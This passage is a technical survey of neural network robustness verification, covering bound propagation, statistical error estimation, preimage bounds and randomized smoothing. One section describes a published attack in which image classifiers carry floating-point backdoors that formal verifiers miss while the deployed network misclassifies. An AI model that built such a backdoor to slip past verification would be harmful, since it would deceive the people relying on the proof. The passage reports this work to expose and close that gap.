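The problem grows with the number of flat surfaces that meet at a corner. The certificate always fails in the small cube opposite the corner, yet about 21% of the points there are robust in two dimensions and about 99.8% in ten. Some of these robust points are much farther from the boundary than the certificate requires.

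A larger network can approximate the rounded arc with many short straight pieces. In Leino's two-dimensional example, two hidden neurons were enough for the ideal boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. Training also encourages rounding off corners only near training images, so a similar corner near a test image may stay sharp. Leino proves that Lipschitz certificates can cover every robust point if training can select any Lipschitz function that produces the same decisions, and suggests developing smooth activation functions for this purpose.

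This argument doesn't apply directly to boxes. If we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the point (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is 0.8ε from the boundary, which matches the function's value. The safe set then has a square corner too. IBP loses precision mainly because it ignores the dependence between units, and this problem would remain even if every boundary had an ideal shape.

### When the deployed network computes something else

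Verification usually assumes that a network calculates with exact real numbers. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost to rounding.

Earlier work, including the ExactLine paper, treated such errors as small inaccuracies in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can exploit them to make a network behave completely differently from its verified version. They gave an MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes the sum above, and used the neuron's output to switch on a backdoor. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

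They built other backdoors that react to the order of additions. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, and then subtracts 2⁵³. In that order, 64-bit arithmetic gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0. A verifier that uses only the first order gets bounds that don't contain 0, so it misses the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, on 100 MNIST images. All ten missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based backdoor. The second result is more theoretical, because that backdoor did not activate in any of the eight deployment environments they tried. Two simpler order-based backdoors did activate in some environments. All the verifiers detected one, but most missed the other.

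IBP can give sound bounds for the deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as that network. Those details must then stay fixed in deployment, but parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The backdoors require an attacker who can alter the network before verification. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small, so they are less likely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin.

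### How large a network can be

The computation and memory needed for verification depend heavily on how tight the bounds must be. IBP needs only two passes, but the tighter methods store extra information for every neuron. Cullen and colleagues describe bound propagation as infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's 2026 experiments, run on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each, show these requirements in more detail.

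| Network | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet for CIFAR-100 | 95 MB of weights, about 24 million parameters | α-CROWN proved the property without splitting the problem |
| Vision transformer | About 75,000 parameters | Ten rounds of splitting, with bounds on 78 subproblems |
| Network with one very wide hidden layer | More than a billion weights | CROWN bounds only |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. For an MNIST network with only 1.5 MB of weights, the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN took up about 1.5 GB, because the verifier stores slopes for every neuron in each of thousands of subproblems. For the ResNet, they took up more than 4 GB. Dividing the weights between the two cards therefore saved almost no memory for these networks. On the very wide network, where the verifier did not adjust slopes, splitting both the weights and the related matrices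 cut peak memory from 26.8 GB on one card to 13.5 GB on each of two.

The ResNet result shows that some properties of image networks of a practical size can be proved, but not that every property can. Each proof also covers only one box, so verifying the area around another image requires a new computation.

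## Measuring how much of a region is misclassified

When a verifier returns "unknown" for a box, the classifier may be wrong on half of the box, a millionth of it or none of it. Random sampling can estimate the misclassified share of the region, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution gets the wrong class. The estimate can tell these cases apart unless the share is too small.

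Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define this share with a function s that measures how badly the network does on an input x. If z_i(x) is the score of class i and c is the reference class, then

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of (z_i(x) − z_c(x))

share = P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from the stated distribution

The function is negative when class c has the highest score, and zero or positive when another class matches or beats it.

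The measured share depends on which class counts as correct. Webb and colleagues use the class that the network assigns to the original image, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) does the same. An image that the network gets wrong can then have a misclassified share of zero, if every noisy copy receives the same wrong class. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues use the true label instead.

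### Counting errors in random draws

Suppose n independent draws contain k errors. The Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into an upper limit on the share. For a confidence of 1 − α, the limit is the share at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly α. If there are no errors, this means (1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α) / n

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/n. At 99.9% confidence it is 6.9/n. A few errors don't ruin the test, but they make it longer:

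| Errors found | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Draws needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

These formulas don't depend on the number of input dimensions, because they use only whether each draw is classified correctly. Three million draws with no errors give the same upper limit on the misclassified fraction in 2 dimensions as in 3,072.

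The tester has to fix n in advance, because someone who starts again after every error will eventually get three million clean draws in a row, even if the true share is well above one in a million. *PRoA* (2022) avoids this with an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, which stays valid when the results determine when to stop. In one of its examples, the goal is 99.9% confidence that fewer than 1% of the altered inputs are adversarial. The adaptive method needs many more draws than Clopper–Pearson, which needs 688 clean draws for that claim. Even the ordinary Hoeffding inequality needs about 34,500.

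Recording a numerical quantity for each draw, rather than only whether the classifier was right, can reduce the number of draws needed. *CC-Cert* (2021) uses the distribution of such a quantity. In one test, almost 60% of the images had a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ under brightness changes of up to 40%, with a stated confidence of 1 − 2⁻³⁰. Establishing the same bound at that confidence by counting errors would take about 208 million draws per image, all classified correctly.

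Plain counting soon takes too much computing time. Webb and colleagues spent about an hour on five million draws for one CIFAR-100 image, using a DenseNet with about two million parameters. If none of the draws is misclassified, the misclassified share of the region is below 6 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. Repeating this for all 10,000 test images would take more than a year. Lowering the bound to 10⁻²⁰ for a single image would take nearly seven billion years at the same speed.

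### Estimating very small shares

Webb and colleagues reach much smaller shares with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones:

1. Draw N inputs from the distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the worst tenth of these inputs reach, so the probability of reaching it is about 1/10.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
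4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the probabilities from all the stages.

Estimating a misclassified share of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 20 stages. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per stage, this requires about 200 million runs of the network, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for plain random sampling.

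Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 properties, 172 of which have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, while ten billion plain draws found none for eight of them. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain draws. The eight misses are consistent with the binomial limit, because ten billion draws without a counterexample show only that counterexamples make up a share below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

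The method also works on image-sized inputs. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its estimates closely matched those from plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them. CIFAR-10 needed more random steps per stage than MNIST. On the DenseNet, an estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

Unlike the binomial limit, splitting gives an estimate with no guaranteed confidence. Any error it finds is real, but its random steps may miss a separate pocket of errors, and the estimate is unbiased only if those steps sample each stage perfectly. The algorithm also needs a cutoff at which to stop if it finds no errors. In one MNIST experiment, it treated any share below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero.

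That experiment tracked a network while it was being trained on provable bounds for boxes of radius 0.1. For boxes of radius 0.3, the misclassified share began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. The verifier could not have shown this because it ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3.

### What the choice of distribution decides

Two testers can report very different misclassified shares for the same network at the same radius if they use different kinds of noise. Zhang and colleagues measured ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under three kinds. The table gives the average misclassified share at a radius of 0.12, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

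| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Uniform noise | 29.5% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.7% | 29.5% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 5.2% | 8.5% | 8.7% |

The networks rank in the same order in every column, but their shares differ between columns. The network trained on uniform noise has a share of 29.5% under uniform noise and 51.9% under Laplace noise. Part of this difference may come from the size of the noise, since two kinds of noise with the same nominal radius can have different typical lengths.

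If only the mean and covariance of the inputs are known, the share of violations can still be limited under every distribution that has them. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) derives conditions that keep this share at or below ε by capping the conditional value at risk, the average of a safety measure over the worst share ε of inputs. The method describes each activation function by quadratic inequalities and checks the conditions with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices.

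Covering every such distribution makes the requirement much stricter. If a flat boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, a Gaussian distribution puts 1% of its probability beyond it, but another distribution with the same mean and covariance can put up to 15.6% there. To limit the share to at most 1% for all of them, the boundary must be 9.95 standard deviations away. The matrices also grow with the total number of neurons. One of Kishida's examples is a control system with two state variables.

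A tester can also measure a region using the distribution of real data. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) takes a region that a verifier has checked and counts how many fresh examples fall inside it. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit gives a lower bound on the share of future data that the proof covers. For small boxes around training images, that share would be tiny because new photographs rarely fall inside them.

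### Preimage bounds: describing where an output occurs

The preimage of an output is the set of inputs in a region for which the network gives that output. If the output is a wrong class, the preimage is the set of errors. It shows where the errors are, which the misclassified share alone does not, and its volume gives the share.

Computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, therefore accept a small share of wrong inputs in return for a much faster answer. Their algorithm, RF-ProVe, builds an approximate preimage out of boxes:

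1. Draw 20,000 inputs uniformly from the region and record whether the network gives the specified output on each.
2. Train many decision trees on random selections of these inputs. Each tree repeatedly cuts the region along one coordinate, down to a depth of five cuts, so every leaf of the tree is a box.
3. Keep the boxes in which every training input gives the specified output.
4. Test each box with n new random inputs and discard it if any of them gives a different output. A box that already contains n training inputs skips this test.
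5. Remove duplicate boxes and estimate how much of the preimage the remaining ones cover. Stop once the coverage reaches a chosen target.

The number n comes from a 1942 result on tolerance limits by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If less than a fraction R of a box gives the specified output, the chance that all n draws do so is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to the permitted risk δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R

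This is another form of the rule for zero errors. The main experiments use R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives n = 1,379.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. Among 1,000 candidate boxes that all fall just short of the required purity, about one will pass by chance. Dividing δ by 1,000 would extend the 99.9% confidence to all the boxes jointly and only double the number of draws, to about 2,760 per box. The shortcut in step 4 is a more serious gap, because a tree selects a box based on agreement among the training inputs inside it, so those inputs are not an independent test.

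Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe on an aircraft collision-avoidance system (VCAS) and three reinforcement learning controllers. They compared it with an exact method and with PREMAP, which proves that every point in its boxes gives the specified output.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
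| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe stayed below the permitted 0.5% of wrong inputs on every task, so the gaps in the argument did little harm here. Its advantage was largest on Dubinsrejoin, where PREMAP missed the 90% coverage target. Without the new draws in step 4, the share of wrong inputs rose to about 3.5% on Lunarlander and 3.4% on Dubinsrejoin, the harder tasks, but only to 0.39% on Cartpole.

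All these tasks have fewer than 15 inputs. Marzari and colleagues also tested synthetic data with up to 30 inputs and a looser purity requirement of 95%, and coverage stayed above 75%. They left out MNIST and CIFAR because a box of pixel values has no clear meaning for a safety analysis, and because competing methods already struggled with Dubinsrejoin.

The theoretical guarantee on coverage also weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. If the true preimage consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box the trees can resolve, the theorem guarantees a coverage of ((k − 2)/k)^d in d dimensions. For k = 10 this is 26% in six dimensions, 0.1% in 30 and about 10⁻²⁹⁸ in 3,072. The theorem also requires enough training examples to fill each of the smallest boxes. At a depth of five cuts, that takes 1.4 million examples in two dimensions and about 10⁴⁶²⁷ for CIFAR-10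 images, so 20,000 are too few even in two dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the coverage figures in the table, which are estimates from 10,000 random points.

Tolerance limits can also speed up bound propagation. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) samples inputs from a box, records the smallest and largest value that each neuron receives, and uses these ranges in place of guaranteed ones. The output bounds then hold with a chosen confidence on at least a chosen fraction of the box, so they support a volume constraint rather than a worst-case one.

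### Probabilistic hulls: adding up proved parts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a range that is certain to contain the true share. Like ApproxLine's bounds on a latent segment, their result is a proof about a share, but it covers a region with volume. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. A probabilistic hull is a box lined up with that distribution, so its probability is simply the product of one factor per coordinate. (It is not a convex hull of data points.) The algorithm works as follows:

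1. Begin with one box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability, and mark it "unknown".
2. Take the unknown box with the highest probability and draw sample inputs from it, some from the Gaussian distribution and some uniformly.
3. If the sample contains both safe and unsafe inputs, draw again and keep mainly those whose outputs lie close to the safety boundary.
4. Fit a regression tree to the sample. Its cuts tend to follow the boundary, which leaves large boxes on either side.
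5. Use CROWN to bound the network's output on each new box, and mark the box "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".
6. Repeat from step 2 until the unknown boxes carry little enough probability.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit L on the probability of a safe output. Subtracting the total probability of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper limit U. The algorithm uses samples only to choose where to cut, and uses CROWN to prove that a box is safe or unsafe, so an unlucky sample can widen the range but can't make it wrong. The algorithm can stop at any time, and U − L is the probability it has not resolved.

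| Benchmark | Inputs | Gap, Li and colleagues | Gap, ProbStar | Time, Li and colleagues | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | 0.015–0.076 | 0.046–0.120 | 47–386 s | 145–747 s |
| Rocket lander, four tests | 9 | 0.079–0.652 | 0.357–0.832 | 13–34 s | 117–225 s |

ProbStar, an earlier method that tracks sets of inputs through the network, works only with ReLU. It ran on a CPU while the new method used a GPU, but the new method was faster even without parallel computing. A simpler algorithm that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish any ACAS Xu test within two hours. Li and colleagues had tuned their settings on the network with the narrowest ACAS Xu gap, so that result may make their method look slightly better than it is.

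For one of the aircraft networks, the method proves that the probability of a safe output is between 92.4% and 99.2%. At least 0.8% of the inputs are therefore unsafe, and the red (unsafe) boxes in such a map show where many of them are. On the hardest rocket test, the range is 65 percentage points wide, so it gives very little information about the probability.

About 1,000 random draws would give a 95% confidence interval as narrow as the best gap in the table, in any number of dimensions. Hull generation takes more work, but it gives certainty and a map of the errors. The amount of work also depends on the dimension. Cutting every coordinate once makes 32 boxes with five inputs, 512 with nine and about 10⁹²⁵ with 3,072. Following the boundary avoids many of these cuts, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.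 The inputs in these experiments were all far smaller than images.

### What a small share can hide

For a flat boundary, the error share fixes the distance to the nearest error. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate to an image. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with the same σ. If p is the share of noisy copies beyond the boundary and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the distance is

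−σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the case σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, where the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. The formula for this distance doesn't contain the dimension d, but the typical length of the noise is σ√d, which grows from 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error to a CIFAR-10 image is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

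Reducing the share moves the boundary away very slowly:

| Error share | Clean draws needed at 95% confidence | Distance to a flat boundary, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.23 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.48 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.93 |
| 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ | 3 × 10⁶⁶⁹ | 5.54 |

Three million clean draws are thus consistent with an error at less than a tenth of the typical noise length.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula predicts the distances that attacks find. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance PGD found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

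One photograph of a panda shows the limits of such predictions. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of its noisy copies (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

A theorem also covers boundaries of any shape, but it concerns a different distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the form given by *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), starts from any set A with probability Φ(a) under the standard Gaussian. The set of points within distance η of A then has a probability of at least Φ(a + η). If A is the set of errors and a + η = 0, at least half of the probability lies within η of an error. For noise of scale σ, this gives

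median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

when p is below one half. The two sides are equal for a flat boundary, which keeps errors as far from the typical noisy copy as their share allows. The same share scattered in many small pockets would be closer.

The inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy is from the nearest error, but not how far the clean image is. Suppose the network correctly classifies everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies everything beyond. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image and so only 0.17 from the nearest error, within the limit of 0.23, while the clean image is 5.71 from its nearest error. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors can lie right beside the clean image and have almost no effect on p.

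The inequality can therefore prove that errors are close to noisy copies, but a small misclassified share can't prove that errors are far from anything. Randomized smoothing uses noisy samples to guarantee a distance, but only for a smoothed classifier that replaces the original. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes results in which even a classifier with no ordinary test error has adversarial examples because of the geometry of the problem.

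Similar limits apply to uniform noise. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the inequality to a cube by mapping Gaussian points to uniform ones. If one millionth of a box of radius 8/255 around an image is misclassified, the same mapping implies that at least half of the box's points lie within Euclidean distance 0.12 of a misclassified point. For comparison, a typical point in the box is about 1.0 from the centre.

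Ford and colleagues tested the inequality by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error share. Such a network can gain little robustness around noisy images unless it also makes fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced those errors, but an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small changes around clean images without making fewer errors in noise.

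The error share is hard to reduce to zero. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Counting errors on noisy images is still a useful check on claims of robustness, because it does not depend on gradients. Several published ImageNet defences that owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking did not improve accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

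## Turning noisy samples into a guarantee for every point of a ball

An image can still have an adversarial example right beside it even if the network misclassifies few of its noisy copies. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most frequent class. A tiny region of errors beside the image then has little effect on the result, because few noisy copies land in it.

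Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call the original network the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half. Then g returns that class at every point within Euclidean distance

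R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. For the base classifier, this formula only predicted the distance to the nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, R is a proven lower bound, whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundaries.

### Why moving the noise changes the vote only gradually

An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The proof finds the largest effect this can have on the vote:

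1. Let A be the set of inputs that f assigns to the winning class. Noise centred at x lands in A with probability p.
2. At any point, divide the density of the moved noise by the density of the original noise. This ratio grows in the direction of δ and stays constant in all directions at right angles to it.
3. Among all sets with probability p under the original noise, the one that loses most from the move consists of the points with the lowest ratios. It is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
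4. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ from the centre, so the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. A change of length 0.5 leaves the winning class with at least 91% of the vote, and a change of length 1 leaves it with at least 63%.

If p is all we know about the base classifier, no larger radius can be guaranteed, because the base classifier might have the flat boundary of step 3. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and colleagues derived a valid but loose radius from differential privacy, Li and colleagues tightened it, and Cohen and colleagues found the optimal one.

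Salman and colleagues then derived the same radius from a Lipschitz property. If p(x) is the probability of a class under noise centred at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise therefore limits how steep this function can be, however steep the network itself is.

### What 100,000 copies can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

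1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower limit on p with the binomial method, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.9. No input can get a larger radius with these settings, even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere.

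| Copies that agree, out of 100,000 | Lower limit on p | Certified radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.9 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.1 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.1 |

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, a radius of 4σ requires about 220,000 copies, 5σ about 24 million and 6σ about seven billion. Increasing σ raises the maximum radius in proportion, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

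The guarantee covers every point of the ball, including any an attacker might choose. If the class is correct, the smoothed classifier satisfies the worst-case constraint on that ball, though the base classifier may still make errors there. For each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so up to ten false certificates among 10,000 test images would be unsurprising.

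A deployed system also has to estimate g from a finite number of copies, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its ball, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that the winner stays the same under the exact probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite sample will be enough to identify that winner.

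Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, while prediction with 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds. Smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. In 2019, it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

The base classifier must classify very noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, about 15 times the largest radius certifiable at that σ. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with noise augmentation at the same σ. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training, and names this requirement and the large number of samples as randomized smoothing's two key limitations.

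Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The smoothed classifiers they used had ordinary accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% respectively. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can move one value across its whole range or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

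### From Euclidean balls to boxes

Gaussian noise certifies a Euclidean ball because its density depends only on the distance from the centre. A ball of radius R in d dimensions contains a box of radius R/√d, so for a fixed R, the guarantee for changes to every pixel weakens as images get larger. To cover the usual CIFAR-10 box of radius 8/255, R must be at least 1.74. At σ = 0.5, this is just below the ceiling of 1.9 and requires the winning class to have a probability of at least 99.97%. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the same box requires an R of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

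The formula for R doesn't contain d, and Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If we enlarge an image from 56×56 to 224×224 pixels, averaging each 4×4 block would reduce the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of four, so the larger image can carry four times the noise with its content equally visible. R can then be four times as large, but √d is also four times as large, so the box inside the ball stays the same size.

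Uniform noise over a box might seem the natural way to certify a box, but it does much worse. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, list the certified box radius for uniform noise of half-width λ as

2λ · (1 − (3/2 − p)^(1/d))

If the centre moves by t in every coordinate, the old and new boxes share a fraction (1 − t/2λ)^d of their volume, which shrinks very quickly in high dimensions. Even with p = 1, the certified radius on a CIFAR-10 image is only 0.00045λ.

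### SmoothMix: mixing towards uncertainty

Training can raise p and so enlarge the certified balls. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) use interpolation for this in *SmoothMix*, having found that smoothed classifiers are often more confident on adversarial examples than on the original images. For a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, the correct class received an average of 66.4% of the vote on unmodified test images, while the leading wrong class received 82.0% on adversarial examples up to a distance of 5 from the originals.

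Jeong and colleagues argue that such confident errors take up space that could belong to the original image's ball. Two certified balls with different classes can't overlap, so a large ball around the misclassified point limits the one around the original image. When the two points are 5 apart, this limit is weak, since an 82% vote certifies a radius of only 0.46. Reducing overconfidence during training is a better test of whether it holds back the certificates.

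One training step works as follows:

1. Start at a training image x and take T gradient steps that lower the smoothed probability of its correct class, estimated from m noisy copies. The search has no fixed ball, but its number of steps and step length limit how far it can go. Call the end point x̃.
2. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and form the mixed image (1−λ)x + λx̃.
3. Form the soft label (1−λ)F̂(x) + λ/C. Here F̂(x) is the network's average prediction over noisy copies of x, and the second term adds λ/C to each of the C classes.
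4. Add Gaussian noise to the mixed image and compute the cross-entropy loss with this soft label. Multiply the loss by a weight η and add it to the ordinary loss on noisy copies of x.

For example, if F̂(x) gives "cat" 90% and there are ten classes, the soft label at λ = 1/2 gives "cat" 50%. Mixup moves the label towards the class of another training image, but SmoothMix moves it towards a uniform label. SmoothMix stops halfway because x̃ sometimes still looks like the original class, and a uniform label would be wrong in those cases.

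An optional version replaces x in training with the image reached after the first gradient step, keeping the correct label. This adds some ordinary adversarial training with almost no extra computation. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv is adversarial training applied to the smoothed classifier, and Consistency penalizes predictions that vary between noisy copies.

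| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 16.1% | 0.720 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0% | 49.2% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 0.715 |
| SmoothMix, first step as x | 61.8% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 19.8% | 0.737 |

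The average radius counts misclassified images as zero. SmoothMix improves greatly over noise augmentation, but its advantage over Consistency is small and appears mainly at large radii. The version with the highest average radius loses nearly four percentage points of accuracy at radius 0. A ball of radius 1.75 contains the box of radius 8/255, so the last version certifies that whole box for about a fifth of the test images.

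The results on MNIST were similar. At σ = 1, SmoothMix with η = 5 and the first step used as x raised certified accuracy at radius 2.75 from 5.8% to 22.4%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 96.3% to 93.3%. Confining the adversarial search to a ball made the gains smaller, which supports the idea that distant errors matter. A single large step worked almost as well as many small ones of the same total length, so the search can be crude.

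All five rows of the table use the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as a function of p alone, so it applies to any base classifier. Mixing only affects how large p becomes. Smoothing a network trained without mixing still gives a valid certificate, though usually a smaller one. But a network trained with SmoothMix has no certificate if it is used without smoothing, because training drew noisy samples around half of each segment, which guarantees nothing about the points between those samples.

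### Different noise for different pixels

Hong and colleagues replace the single noise level with a separate one for each pixel value. Their proof divides each coordinate by its noise level, which makes the noise equally wide in all directions. It then applies the standard theorem and scales the coordinates back. The certified ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions with the most noise.

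Suppose an image has two pixels and the ordinary certified radius is 1. With noise multipliers of 0.5 and 2, the certified ellipse has the same area as a disc of radius 1, but the largest disc inside it has radius only 0.5. Hong and colleagues report both the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid and a measure of size based on the geometric mean of the noise levels. In 3,072 dimensions, raising that mean by 10% multiplies the volume by about 10¹²⁷, even if the largest ball doesn't grow.

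They tested a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, and noise chosen for each image by an additional network. The third version performed best, reaching 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table. The additional network added almost no time on ImageNet, where certification took 27.43 seconds per image instead of 27.09.

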